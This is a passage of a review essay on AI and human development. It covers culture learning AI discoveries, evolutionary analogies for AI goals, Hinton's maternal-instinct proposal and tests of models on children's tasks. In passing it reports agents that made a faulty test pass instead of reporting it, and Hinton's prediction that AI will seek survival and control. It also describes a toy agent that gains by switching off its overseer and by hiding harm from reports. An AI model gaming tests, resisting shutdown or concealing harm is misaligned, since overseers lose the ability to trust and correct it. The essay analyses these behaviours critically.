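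None of these solutions could have been copied from an existing text. People did pose the problems, define the terms and build the proof checkers, as Farrell and Shalizi could point out. But a human mathematician who solves an old problem depends on the same inheritance, and we still call the solution a discovery.

A better reply is that mathematics isn't the external world Gopnik had in mind. A proof checker gives a quick and definite answer, while an experiment in biology may take months and be inconclusive. The agents that explored unfamiliar games and ran AI experiments came closer to meeting her condition, since they changed their plans in response to what happened. But they worked inside computers, on problems people had chosen, and their weights stayed the same.

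### Whether people keep what a machine discovers

A machine's discovery becomes part of human culture only if people learn it and pass it on. Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026), in *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, tested this with 1,155 people and a game that punishes short-sightedness. Players make ten moves through a network, and each move gains or loses points. Someone who avoids losses can earn at most

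10 × 200 = 2,000 points.

A player who accepts three losses of 50 early on reaches a part of the network where moves earn 400, and can earn up to

7 × 400 − 3 × 50 = 2,650 points.

The machine was a small neural network that learned by reinforcement, with no human examples. It first settled on the short-sighted strategy, then found the better one. It trained on 1,000 networks in about five minutes, while people in the first generation had time to practise on six.

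The researchers formed 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half of the populations, three of the first-generation players were machines. Each player in later generations saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation and chose one to copy. They knew that some players might be machines, but not which ones.

One of the 600 people in the all-human populations discovered the better strategy, and four others learned it. People learned it in all 15 populations that began with machines, and nine of those populations kept it to the end. In their last generation, every player's chain of teachers led back to a machine. Players met new networks throughout, so they had learned a general strategy rather than a particular route. In each generation, about 30 to 50 per cent of players also described the strategy in writing.

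In this experiment the machine was a source of culture as well as a means of passing it on. But Brinkmann and colleagues designed the game so that people would rarely find the best strategy yet could easily learn it. In pilot versions, strategies that required long, exact sequences of moves were too hard for people to pass on. Visible scores also helped the strategy spread, since 87 per cent of players copied the highest scorer available.

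Outside the laboratory, people have learned more from some AI systems than from others. Professional Go players have improved by studying the program AlphaGo. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, has not given biologists comparable new intuitions, so they use its results but can't reason as it does. Mathematicians can at least read a proof. *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026), another paper written with help from AI, cited the spanning-tree algorithm within days, although a citation doesn't show how well anyone has absorbed the idea.

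### Training data, discovery and social role

The phrase "cultural technology" combines claims about where language models get their knowledge, what they can discover and what they do in society, and each claim needs its own evidence.

Language models get most of their knowledge from people. They learn from human text and human ratings, and even their mathematical discoveries build on human work. However, checkable rewards let a model learn from its own attempts too, so its training signal no longer comes only from people. Learning mostly from others also doesn't prevent discovery, since mathematicians learn almost everything they know from teachers and books and still prove new theorems.

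Language models can make discoveries. They have produced new mathematics, and GPT-5 matched adults at working out the rules of a simple machine. It is still plausible that they discover much less where they can't easily check their ideas. That would explain why mathematics has advanced so fast while the models in TasteVal found nothing fundamentally new, though the human experts there didn't either. Nobody has yet shown a language model learning about the physical world over months, as a toddler does.

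The claim about society doesn't depend on the other two. A model that proves theorems can still change how people write letters, find information and run governments. Farrell and colleagues worry that models will make culture more uniform, because models are most accurate about what is common in their training text. Farrell and Shalizi argue that if senior officials rely on model-written reports, their subordinates can slant the documents the model summarises. These are reasonable predictions from the history of print, markets and bureaucracy, but so far they rest mainly on analogy. The analogy with print is also incomplete, because language models, unlike printing presses, can write things their owners could learn from.

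## Evolved drives, moral development and the values of AI systems

A machine that can make discoveries needs goals that lead it to use them well. Humans are the most intelligent learners we can study, and most of them come to care about others to some degree. Researchers have asked how people acquire their values through evolution and childhood, and whether AI developers could copy this process or should treat it as a warning.

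### Goals that stand in for reproduction

Natural selection favours genes that spread, but few people care about spreading their genes as such. People want food, sex, status and company because these desires tended to lead to surviving children in our ancestors' environment. Such desires are proxies for spreading genes, and they serve that purpose only while they still have that effect.

Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) with Eliezer Yudkowsky, said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that a taste for sugar and fat led our ancestors to eat healthily but now leads people to Oreos and fast food. The book's other examples include contraception and the artificial sweetener sucralose, according to Hanson's summary in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025). Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that knowing the process that shaped a mind does little to help predict what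 it will want in new circumstances.

When ripe fruit is the sweetest food available, an animal that seeks sweetness eats the same things as one that seeks nourishment, so selection doesn't favour either. The two goals lead to different behaviour only when the animal finds something like sucralose, which is sweet but provides almost no energy. Similarly, a developer who rewards answers that people rate highly can't tell from the ratings whether the model has learned to give correct answers or to please the raters. The number rules in the first section had the same problem, because they all fit the existing observations but predicted different values for the next one.

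This warning is sound, and AI systems already provide small examples, such as the agents that made a faulty test pass instead of reporting it. But the warning doesn't include an estimate of how far a trained system's goals will drift or how much harm will follow. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* objects that Yudkowsky and Soares offer an analogy instead of evidence, and no testable theory. The objection is fair against their prediction that such systems would kill everyone, which needs much more support than an analogy with the human taste for sugar.

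The warning also doesn't imply that machines will share our particular vices. *The Selfish Machine* describes the optimists' argument that an AI has no reason to want dominance because it did not evolve by natural selection. Even if the optimists are right, training could give a machine some other unwanted goal.

### Whether evolution is the right comparison

Quintin Pope thinks that evolution is a poor guide to AI training. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), he was answering the idea that an AI's abilities might suddenly leap ahead and leave its developers' safety methods behind, as human abilities leapt ahead of evolution. He explains the human leap by culture. If a brain adjusts itself twice a second, then in 20 years it makes

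2 × 60 × 60 × 24 × 365 × 20 ≈ 1.26 billion

adjustments, while evolution makes one. In Pope's account, other animals lose all this learning when they die. Even if people pass on only one part in 10,000, culture moves about 100,000 times as fast as evolution. AI developers don't throw away billions of steps of learning for each step they keep, so they have no comparable reserve to release.

The calculation assumes that one adjustment in a brain is worth at least as much as one generation of selection, which nobody has measured. A reply, *We don't understand what happened with culture enough*, also calls Pope's version of evolutionary history misleading. Apes, for example, learn from one another, so the contrast between humans and other animals is less sharp than he suggests.

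Pope argues that each brain learns its likes and dislikes from its own rewards, so a person today is not a mind that trained on the savannah and then moved to the city. Someone who grows up with ice cream has had a different training run from someone who grew up without it. Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain for clues to AI safety, makes a similar argument in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*. He compares the genome to the program code, a lifetime of learning to the training run, and the adult to the trained system. In his scheme, engineers take evolution's place by deliberately writing the code.

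Learning within a lifetime is the better comparison for how present-day models get their goals, but part of the warning still applies. If the genome corresponds to code that an engineer writes, then the reward for sweetness is a badly specified reward that people learned to pursue. An engineer can also choose a bad reward for a model, but can at least test and change it.

Pope argues that to repeat evolution's mistake, a developer would have to build an inner learner whose objective ignores human values, give it billions of times more optimisation than the outer process gets, and let it run unsupervised. He thinks no sane developer would do this. His argument would be somewhat weaker if someone built the two-loop design of Dupoux and colleagues, in which the learner would spend a whole simulated life following its own internal rewards. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*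 objects more broadly that understanding one episode in human history is no reason to stop citing evolution altogether, and that the same standard would rule out most arguments from precedent.

Other writers accept the comparison with evolution but draw a more optimistic conclusion. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* argues that human intelligence has been a huge success in evolutionary terms because it multiplied our numbers. That is true so far, but a stand-in goal can serve its original purpose for a long time before it stops doing so, and birth rates have fallen in most countries where contraception is easy to get.

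*Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient* suggests comparing training with animal breeding instead. Like a developer, a breeder decides which trait to select for and can check the result before continuing. Soviet researchers began breeding silver foxes for tameness in 1959, and within a few generations they had foxes that sought out human company. Breeders who selected bulldogs for flat faces also got dogs that struggle to breathe, so choosing a trait deliberately doesn't prevent side effects.

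### What the genome can point to

Alex Turner argued in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022) that the genome can't directly encode most human values. Suppose an engineer wants to build an AI that values trees. The AI will learn its own concept of a tree during training, but nobody knows beforehand which parts of the network will represent it, so nobody can write a reward that refers to those parts. Similarly, the genome can't encode a circuit that detects thoughts of death and produces fear, because the brain learns the concept of death during life and has no fixed location for it.

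The genome can, however, specify circuits that connect to nerve cells in predictable locations. The nerve cells that carry signals from the eye are always in the same place, so a gene-built circuit could respond to a cute face and release a reward. Turner infers that the genome supplies fairly simple machinery of this kind, and that learning builds on it to produce motives such as caring about one's family or wanting to catch a cheat.

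Turner considers whether learned concepts might reliably form in the same part of the brain in everyone. People born blind are evidence against this, because their brains develop a very different layout. A circuit wired to the place where sighted people store the concept of a person would miss it in a blind person, yet blind people care about others too. Turner first put the chance that evolution had found a way round this problem at under 4 per cent, then raised it to 8 per cent after a discussion and later lowered it to 3 per cent.

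Readers of the post suggested solutions that need less precision. One pointed out that animals had systems for controlling hunger and other bodily states long before they had large brains, so genes could set goals through those internal signals. Another described "proxy matching", in which a crude inborn detector responds to roughly the right thing early in life and learning then takes over. For example, a gosling follows the first large moving thing it sees, normally its mother, then learns what she looks like. If it sees a person first, it follows the person. Newborn babies' preference for patterns with more detail in the upper half may direct them to faces in the same way.

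Turner's argument holds up against these replies if "directly" means a circuit that recognises the finished concept, but it is much weaker as a claim that genes can't steer learning towards particular values. A commenter on *The heritability of human values* estimated that the inborn reward circuitry would take perhaps thousands of lines of code to describe, and an adult's desires millions or billions, which fits the small size of the genome. The post criticises theories like Turner's using behaviour genetics, which studies how genes contribute to differences between people. The criticism and Turner's theory could both be right, because a gene that makes company slightly more rewarding could make people's values differ without containing any concept of friendship.

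Turner's argument is mildly encouraging for engineers. Most people come to care about their friends although no gene can detect the thought of a friend, so simple rewards and learning can be enough to produce such values. But some people with the same inheritance are cruel or indifferent, and Turner doesn't identify which rewards and experiences lead people to care instead.

### Looking for the circuits behind social instincts

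Byrnes has tried to identify those rewards. In his series *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), he divides the brain into a large part that learns almost everything from scratch, mainly the cortex, and a smaller part that is mostly inborn, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. The inborn part supplies drives and rewards. It has no direct access to what the cortex has learned, which raises Turner's problem of how it could respond when you merely think about a friend in pain.

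In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), Byrnes sketched a possible answer. Inborn detectors respond to simple signs of another person, such as a voice or a face. Their output trains a predictor, which gradually learns to respond to the thought of a person as well. Thinking about how someone else feels also briefly produces a faint version of that feeling. An inborn circuit that receives both signals at once can make another person's pain unpleasant, even though no gene encodes the concept of pain in others.

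This is the most promising way to turn evolved values into a method, because it would produce a reward function, which an engineer could write down. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) lists the same general goal, inferring the brain's reward functions, among its proposals for using neuroscience to make AI safer. But Byrnes's circuit is still a hypothesis, and neuroscientists would have to find it in real brains. Engineers would then need to know whether it produces kindness in a mind with a different body and upbringing.

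Copying human drives exactly might be unwise. Mineault and colleagues note that humans wage war and favour their own family, race and political side, and recommend copying only selected human properties. Choosing among them may be difficult if the same brain circuits produce both loyalty to friends and hostility to outsiders.

### Hinton's maternal instincts

Geoffrey Hinton, who helped write the 1987 simulation of learning and evolution, has proposed copying one evolved drive. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he predicted that any smart AI agent would soon develop two subgoals, to stay alive and to get more control. A system that is switched off can't achieve whatever goal it has, so these subgoals don't depend on evolved selfishness. He thought attempts to keep such systems submissive would fail because they would be much cleverer than we are. Egan reported in *The 'godfather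 of AI' reveals the only way humanity can survive* that Hinton instead proposed building in "maternal instincts", so that AI would care about people even after it surpassed them.

Hinton's main argument is that a mother and her baby are the only example we have of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. He attributes this control to evolution, explaining that a mother can't bear the sound of her baby crying, that hormones reward her for looking after it, and that she really cares (Zhao, 2025). He also expects that most AI mothers would not want to remove their maternal instinct "because they don't want us to die", as quoted in *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies should imbue AI models* (Rogelberg, 2025).

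Evolved care is more conditional than this suggests. A mother shares half her genes with each of her children, so selection favours giving more care to one child only while

*B* > *C*,

where *B* is the increase in that child's chance of survival and *C* is the resulting loss in the expected number of her other surviving children. The child shares all its genes with itself and half with a full sibling, so selection favours its demanding more until *B* falls to *C*/2. If another month of nursing adds 0.10 to the child's chance of survival and takes away 0.15 of a future sibling, the mother does better to stop and the child does better to go on crying. The biologist Robert Trivers described this conflict in 1974. The baby's control over its mother therefore has limits, and selection set them in favour of her genes. An AI shares no genes with us, so developers would have to supply both the care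 and its limits.

The proposal also leaves open what good care is. Rousse (2026), in *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, draws on Gopnik's view that a good caregiver supports another person's growing ability to act for themselves. Brian Christian, a writer on AI whom Rousse discusses, adds that carers often override what someone wants in the moment for that person's own good. This is reasonable with a toddler who wants to play in the road, but with adults it could turn into control, or into a kind of spoiling in which people gradually stop doing things for themselves. In Hinton's comparison, people would also remain the weaker party permanently, unlike babies, who grow up.

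Fei-Fei Li, a computer vision researcher, raised a similar objection to the maternal framing and called for AI that preserves human dignity and agency. Emmett Shear, who runs an AI alignment company, would rather build cooperative relationships between people and AI than instil human values. Neither reply addresses Hinton's worry about what happens when one partner is far more capable than the other.

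Yann LeCun, a co-author of the A-B-M design, replied that Hinton's proposal was a simpler version of his own. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* reports that LeCun wants to hard-wire systems so that they can only pursue the goals people give them, within guardrails such as empathy and "Don't run people over". His earlier design had a fixed module that could reward a machine for perceiving joy in people nearby. *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* argues that this design leaves alignment unsolved. Turner's argument gives one reason for doubt, which is that the machine has to learn the concept of "joy in people nearby", so a fixed module can't look it up. If the module detects smiles instead, it rewards the machine for a stand-in for joy.

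### Specifying care in a toy world

Hinton admitted in 2025 that he didn't know how to build such an instinct. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026) describes a small attempt, which shows how much a designer has to specify. In its simulated world, people sometimes ask for water, and an agent has two steps to bring it. The water may be poisoned, and if it is, the agent can replace it. The agent also earns a reward for a separate task. Balogh reversed Hinton's roles for training, so a "mother" network teaches the agent which actions are acceptable and is then removed.

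Balogh proved that a learner whose objective and inputs don't depend on what happens to other people will learn the same behaviour if someone swaps the labels for help and harm. Concern for others therefore has to come from outside the learner's own reward. He supplied it as a fixed scale on which poisoning someone scores 0, leaving a request unanswered scores 0.2 and everything else scores 1.

A penalty for doing harm was not enough. If helping earns 3 and harm incurs a penalty *c*, the agent prefers to do harm once its own task pays more than

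3 + *c*.

A penalty of 100 fails once the task's reward exceeds 103. Balogh therefore used a veto, which removes unacceptable actions before the agent compares rewards. The veto must also account for later harm. If the water is poisoned and two steps remain, the agent harms nobody immediately by doing its own task, but it then has too little time to replace the water and deliver it.

Balogh compared different vetoes in 162 starting situations, some from a second world in which the agent chooses what to say to someone.

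| What the veto considered | Situations ending in avoidable harm | Average reward from the agent's own task |
|---|---|---|
| No veto | 144 | 68.67 |
| Immediate harm only | 18 | 35.52 |
| Immediate and later harm | 0 | 22.73 |

Balogh acknowledges that the perfect score depended on a person supplying the scale of harm and on the agent having a correct model of what its actions would do. When he allowed two people to ask for water at once, actions that left someone thirsty still passed the old measure. When he gave the agent a way to hide what it had done, a version that learned from reports of harm caused 22 times the unavoidable harm, though none was reported. A version that judged the person's actual condition caused only the unavoidable harm.

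The agent also did better by switching off the mother, if it could, unless the reward for helping was at least 82 per cent of the reward for its own task. Balogh raised the agent's incentive to neglect people, but he did not test the effect of making the agent cleverer, which is Hinton's concern.

Balogh's veto is a method, at least for worlds small enough to describe completely. But it works more like LeCun's guardrails than like a mother's love, because the agent obeys it and has no say in whether to keep it. In October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People*, Hinton questioned whether a protective disposition could last in a system able to rewrite its own code. Balogh has no general result on that question. For advanced AI, the maternal instinct is still an analogy that describes the result Hinton wants but not how to get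 it.

### Helpers and hinderers

If babies had a moral sense before anyone taught them one, that would suggest it evolved and can be specified compactly. In *Social evaluation by preverbal infants* (2007), Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom had infants watch a wooden shape with eyes try to climb a hill and fail. One character pushed it up from below, and another pushed it down from above. They then offered the infants both characters and recorded which one each infant reached for.

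Fourteen of the 16 ten-month-olds chose the helper, and so did all 12 six-month-olds. If infants chose at random, at least 14 of 16 would choose the helper in about one experiment in 480, and all 12 of 12 in one in 4,096. When the climber had no eyes and did not move by itself, infants showed no preference, so they did not simply like upward pushes. In another experiment, infants preferred a helper to a neutral character and a neutral character to a hinderer.

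Other laboratories got mixed results. Damian Scarf and colleagues pointed out in 2012 that the climber bounced happily at the top of the hill after the helper's push. When they made it bounce at the bottom instead, infants tended to choose the hinderer. Hamlin replied that their climber's eyes did not point up the hill, which could have hidden its goal from the infants.

ManyBabies, an international group of infant laboratories, then ran the experiment on a much larger scale. Its 37 participating laboratories collected usable data from 567 infants aged five and a half to ten and a half months, and Kelsey Lucca, Francis Yuen and colleagues published the results in 2024. Only 49 per cent chose the helper. In the version with a lifeless object, 56 per cent chose the character that pushed it up. Neither figure differed significantly from chance.

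This is much stronger evidence than the original study of 28 infants, and it counts heavily against a robust preference in this scene at this age. It doesn't rule out that infants evaluate others in different situations or that the preference appears later. But the idea that babies have an inborn moral sense is too uncertain to base an AI design on, and an engineer who took the 2007 result as proof of a simple moral module might have copied something that doesn't exist.

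### How children learn norms

The evidence that children pick up norms from other people is firmer. By the age of three, they protest when a puppet does things the wrong way, as described in the earlier section on copying. They need to see very little to infer a norm. In a 2016 study by Marco Schmidt and colleagues, three-year-olds watched an adult perform a single pointless, seemingly spontaneous action. They treated it as the proper way to act and objected when a puppet did something else.

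Children also grow into the norms of their society. Bailey House, Joan Silk and colleagues (2013) gave 326 children from six societies choices about sharing food. When sharing meant keeping less for themselves, young children behaved similarly in all six societies. From middle childhood, children's choices moved closer to those of adults in their own society. People therefore seem to share a readiness to learn norms, though the norms vary between societies.

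Yet children treat some norms as more than local custom. Judith Smetana (1981) found that preschool children usually thought hitting would be wrong even if their school had no rule against it, but were more willing to accept sitting in the wrong place at story time if no rule forbade it. They may have learned this distinction by seeing that hitting hurts, or an inborn aversion to harm may give some norms more weight. Byrnes's proposed circuits would be one source of such an aversion.

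Some writers want to raise AI much as people raise children. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) compares alignment to socialisation by parents and schools, and proposes relaxing control as an AI matures, as parents do with a teenager. But parents can rely on drives that the teenager inherited, and the teenager will not become vastly more powerful than everyone else. Without evidence that an AI has acquired lasting concern for people, the comparison is a poor reason to relax control.

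### Norm-following as a model for AI

Joel Leibo and colleagues at Google DeepMind and elsewhere developed the idea of norm learning further in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024). They doubt that developers can align AI with a single set of human values, because people disagree and show no sign of converging. They propose instead that AI learn what people consider appropriate in a given setting. A joke that suits a comedy club can be out of place in a hospital, and people usually know this without working it out from principles.

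In the theory of Leibo and colleagues, a person acts by implicitly asking what someone like them does in a situation like this, and completes the pattern from experience. A behaviour becomes a norm when a community regularly encourages it or discourages the alternatives. These reactions, called sanctions, can be as mild as a raised eyebrow. The theory fits existing AI methods well, because a language model already completes patterns learned from human behaviour, and training on people's ratings works somewhat like sanctioning.

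In an earlier simulation by Raphael Köster, Leibo and colleagues (2022), agents gathered berries, including a poisonous kind whose delayed effects made it hard to learn to avoid from individual experience. They learned to avoid it better when others punished anyone who ate it. They did better still when a second rule also banned a harmless berry, because enforcing that rule gave them more practice at enforcing rules in general. Children's readiness to treat pointless actions as obligatory might help human groups in a similar way, though the simulation is only weak evidence of that.

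Of the ideas about moral development, this one comes closest to a usable method. A developer can collect examples of what different communities accept, train a model to recognise the setting, and let people correct it when their standards change. The developer also doesn't need to find a complete list of human values.

The weakness of learning norms from others is that a learner can absorb bad norms as easily as good ones. Whole societies have considered slavery appropriate, and AI agents can learn that cheating is normal from other agents' accepted work. Leibo and colleagues can explain how a community changes its norms, but an AI that only follows those norms has no reason of its own to object to a cruel one. Preschool children who think hitting is wrong even when no rule forbids it may have such a reason, but nobody yet knows how they acquire it.

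## Testing machines with tasks designed for children

Psychologists argued for years over whether infants reached for a helpful character because they approved of helping or because they liked watching something bounce. Researchers who give children's tasks to machines have the same difficulty, because they have to infer from a machine's answer what kind of ability produced it.

Children's tasks are attractive tests for machines because they need little schooling, and because psychologists have spent decades discovering how children can pass them without the ability being tested. How much a pass should count depends on how often a test-taker without the ability would also pass. Suppose 90 per cent of children with an ability pass a test, as do 10 per cent of those without it. By Bayes' rule, a pass then multiplies the odds that a child has the ability by nine. A model trained on hundreds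 of versions of the same test might pass 90 per cent of the time without the ability, in which case a pass would leave the odds unchanged.

Children and models also fail for different reasons. A child has to remember a story while someone tells it, and may get bored. A language model has the whole text available when it answers, but it may reply in the wrong format or refuse to reply. In a video task, a child may miss the crucial moment by looking away, which an experimenter can see, whereas a model may miss it because the few frames it received don't include it.

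### A false-belief story

Theory of mind is the ability to reason about what others believe, want and intend. In the standard test, a child hears a story in which Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne then moves it to a box. The child must say where Sally will look for the marble. A child who says "the basket" has distinguished Sally's belief from the marble's real location. Children usually begin to pass at about age four.

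*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reviews the early results with machines. In a study by Michal Kosinski, GPT-4 solved about as many of 40 newly written false-belief stories as six-year-olds do. Meanwhile, Tomer Ullman made small changes to such stories. In one original story, a character finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and should expect chocolate inside. Ullman made the bag transparent, so the character could see the popcorn. GPT-3.5 passed original stories but often failed to recognise that such a change had corrected the character's belief.

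The two versions together reveal more than either does alone:

| Answer for the ordinary bag | Answer for the transparent bag | Simplest explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Chocolate | Popcorn | The test-taker works out what the character has seen |
| Chocolate | Chocolate | The test-taker follows the label or the usual plot |
| Popcorn | Popcorn | The test-taker reports what is really in the bag |

A three-year-old who always reports the real contents would fail the original story and pass the altered one, so the altered story alone is no better as a test. GPT-3.5's failure also has another possible explanation. *Understanding Large Language Models* suggests that a system trained only on text may have trouble inferring that people can see through a transparent bag. A researcher could check by asking the model whether the character can see the popcorn. If the model's answer is yes and it still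 predicts "chocolate", its problem is with reasoning about beliefs, not transparency.

Other alterations caused worse failures. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) cites a 2025 study in which GPT-4o got 9 per cent of generated stories right and Llama-3.1-70B got none. These older results are worst cases, because the researchers had searched for stories that the models would get wrong. Adults sometimes fail altered stories too, so failing them does not by itself distinguish models from people.

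Sahin and colleagues looked inside language models, mainly Qwen2.5-14B, to see how they solve the standard story. They compared the story with two tasks that have the same structure but involve no beliefs. In one, a photograph shows a scene that has since changed. In the other, a computer program either makes a separate copy of a list or gives the same list a second name, and then changes the original. Only the separate copy keeps the old values.

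Mostly the same parts of the network detected the mismatch in all three tasks. The researchers took the internal signal for "out of date" from the photograph task and added it while the model processed belief stories. This shifted the model's answer slightly more than the signal from the belief stories themselves did. A later group of components looked up the old or the new location. In people, by contrast, one brain region responds much more to false beliefs than to false photographs. The model therefore does more than recall a familiar plot, but much of what it does is general record-keeping. Sahin and colleagues leave open whether it also has machinery specifically for beliefs.

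Passing a test based on a written story also doesn't show that a model can understand a social scene. The story states who left the room, while a viewer of a video has to notice it. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) asked 25 models what pictures and videos implied, such as why someone stops running after a bus. GPT-6 Astra did best, with 53.6 per cent overall and 46.1 per cent on social questions. People, who also gave free-form answers, scored 93.1 and 89.1 per cent.

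### Comparing mistakes as well as scores

*LEVANTE-bench* (Tan, Cardinal and colleagues, 2026) compared models with children at several levels of detail, because two test-takers can get the same score while getting different questions wrong. It used data from 1,547 children aged 5 to 12 in Colombia, Canada and Germany. The six tasks covered vocabulary, sentence understanding, mathematics, theory of mind, completing a pattern of pictures and recognising rotated shapes. The 22 models included GPT 5.3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, which newer models have since overtaken.

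The software picked questions to suit each child, so the children did not all see the same ones. To put everyone on one scale, the researchers estimated each child's ability and each question's difficulty, using a formula like the one Frank used for word learning. In its basic version, a child whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50 per cent chance of answering correctly, and a child whose ability is one unit higher has a 73 per cent chance.

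Larger models were generally more accurate. They did well on language and mathematics but poorly on picture patterns, and all the models scored close to chance on rotated shapes. Specialised vision networks can solve such rotation problems, so this weakness is not a limit of neural networks in general.

Tasks that were hard for children also tended to be hard for the more capable models, though the match was weaker than between two random halves of the children. It was weaker still within individual tasks. Children had the most trouble with multiplication and fractions, while models had the most trouble counting objects in a picture. Children also did better on some kinds of theory-of-mind question than on others (the kinds included emotions, false beliefs and what had really happened), but models did about equally well on each kind.

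To compare mistakes, Tan and colleagues measured how far a model's answers to each question differed from those of children at a given level of ability:

*D* = Σ *d*ᵢ log(*d*ᵢ/*m*ᵢ),

where *d*ᵢ is the share of children who chose option *i* and *m*ᵢ is the share of the model's attempts that did. In mathematics, sentence understanding and theory of mind, the smallest models' answers were closest to those of less able children, who were often younger. Larger models were closer to abler children. In vocabulary and picture patterns, the match depended more on the particular model.

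This measure is sensitive to rare answers. Suppose 70 per cent of children choose the right option and 20 and 10 per cent choose two wrong ones. A model that splits its answers 50, 30 and 20 gets a *D* of about 0.09. A model that always chooses the right option gets about 7.5, because the researchers replaced each zero with a tiny number to keep the formula defined. Most models answered each question about ten times, and an option that a model picks 5 per cent of the time has a 60 per cent chance of not appearing in ten attempts, so small differences in *D* mean little.

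Researchers can also find where a mistake occurs by dividing a task into steps. In *KiVA* (Yiu, Qraitem and colleagues, 2024), people and models saw an everyday object that changed in colour, size, number or orientation. They had to identify the kind of change, then say exactly how the object had changed, and finally choose which of three pictures showed the same change in a new object. The 42 children, aged three to five, did well at every step.

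The models, which are now old, did worse on later steps. OpenAI's o1 was better than the children at naming changes of colour and rotation, but worse at applying changes of number and reflection to a new object. Models often failed the last step even when the researchers told them the rule, so part of their difficulty was applying it. Even so, o1 made more errors on the kinds of change that children found harder.

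### Does the order of acquisition matter?

A ten-year-old who can explain how a set of gears turns surely also understands that a hidden toy still exists. If machines acquire abilities in a different order, developers cannot safely infer an easy ability from a hard one and have to test both. Luo and colleagues, who contrast "growing up" with "scaling up", also suggest that a model that has a complex ability without the simpler abilities it depends on may fail when the complex task changes slightly.

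In *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2024) looked for such gaps by testing 230 models with 1,503 questions about 12 abilities, which they arranged by Piaget's stages. The strongest model was again o1. Its scores, which are now dated, were lowest on some of the abilities that children acquire first.

| Ability | Stage assigned | People | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
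| Knowing that hidden objects persist | Infancy | 88% | 57% |
| Seeing from another's position | Childhood | 92% | 55% |
| Conservation of amounts | Childhood | 89% | 78% |
| Understanding intentions | Adolescence | 82% | 88% |
| Choosing tools | Adolescence | 92% | 98% |

Models that did well on tasks about hidden objects were only slightly more likely to do well on most later abilities. Increasing a model's size helped less with seven of the nine earlier abilities than with the later ones, and larger models were worse at seeing from another's position.

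The stages are less reliable than the scores, because the questions differ from the tasks that children pass at each age. Questions about hidden objects could involve following a ball under shuffled cups, which is much harder than looking longer when a screen appears to pass through a box, as infants do. Li and colleagues classed understanding intentions as a late ability, but infants expect a hand to keep reaching for the same toy.

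The study also tested finished models, so it shows which abilities are weak after training but not which ones appeared first. To find that order, researchers would need copies of a model saved during training. Tan and colleagues knew of no developers who had released such copies for a prominent family of models that take in images and text. Luo and colleagues also accept that high-level intelligence might be possible by a route unlike ours. If so, a missing early ability need not weaken the later ones.

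Li and colleagues also used paired questions, as in the conservation tests described earlier, to find out whether models had the abilities or were relying on shortcuts. *Evaluating Multi-modal Language Models Through Concept Hacking* gives the example of a bridge that looks narrower in the distance but has the same width throughout. In the altered picture, the bridge actually tapers. Some models, including GPT-4o, did well on the originals and worse than chance on the altered versions, and others did the reverse. Unlike people, almost no models did equally well on both.

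Removing the picture is another way to expose a shortcut. In the conservation tests, Luo and colleagues replaced the video frames with blank images. On questions whose correct answer was "the same", the models gave that answer 86 per cent of the time with blank images but only about 60 per cent of the time with the real ones. They had evidently inferred the answer from the wording of the question. Guo and colleagues' test passes this check, since GPT-6 Astra scored only 6.6 per cent without the pictures.

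### Simple questions, asked repeatedly

On Humanity's First Exam, current models differ more in consistency than in single-attempt accuracy. A model solves a group of four variants only if it gets each one right four times. Kelly and colleagues estimated this from six attempts per question.

| Model | Single attempts correct | Groups solved | Maths and symbol groups solved | Vision groups solved |
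|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 98.3% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 97.5% | 77.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 83.3% | 62.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 75.2% | 51.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 25.6% | 30.0% | 21.3% |

If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were random, it would solve about 0.978¹⁶ = 70 per cent of the groups. It solved 92.4 per cent because it failed the same few questions almost every time. Across all 18 models, roughly half of the shortfall came from questions a model never got right, and the rest came from questions it got right only sometimes.

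Most of the wrong answers were visual mistakes, mainly errors about position or direction and miscounted objects. Longer reasoning did little to correct these. It raised the share of maths and symbol groups that Gemini 4 Carbon solved from 55 to 98 per cent, but the share of vision groups only from 67 to 70 per cent.

Kelly and colleagues also found that people and models had trouble with different things. Adults did worst at logical deduction, which models almost always got right. Adults' scores for counting objects and reading text in pictures were among their best, but these tasks were hard for models. Across 19 kinds of question, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. This seems to contradict LEVANTE-bench, where the same tasks tended to be hard for children and the better models. The choice of questions probably explains much of the difference. Tan and colleagues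 used tasks of widely varying difficulty that psychologists had designed for children, while Kelly and colleagues wanted questions that were easy for people and that at least one model had already got wrong.

### Conditions for a fair comparison

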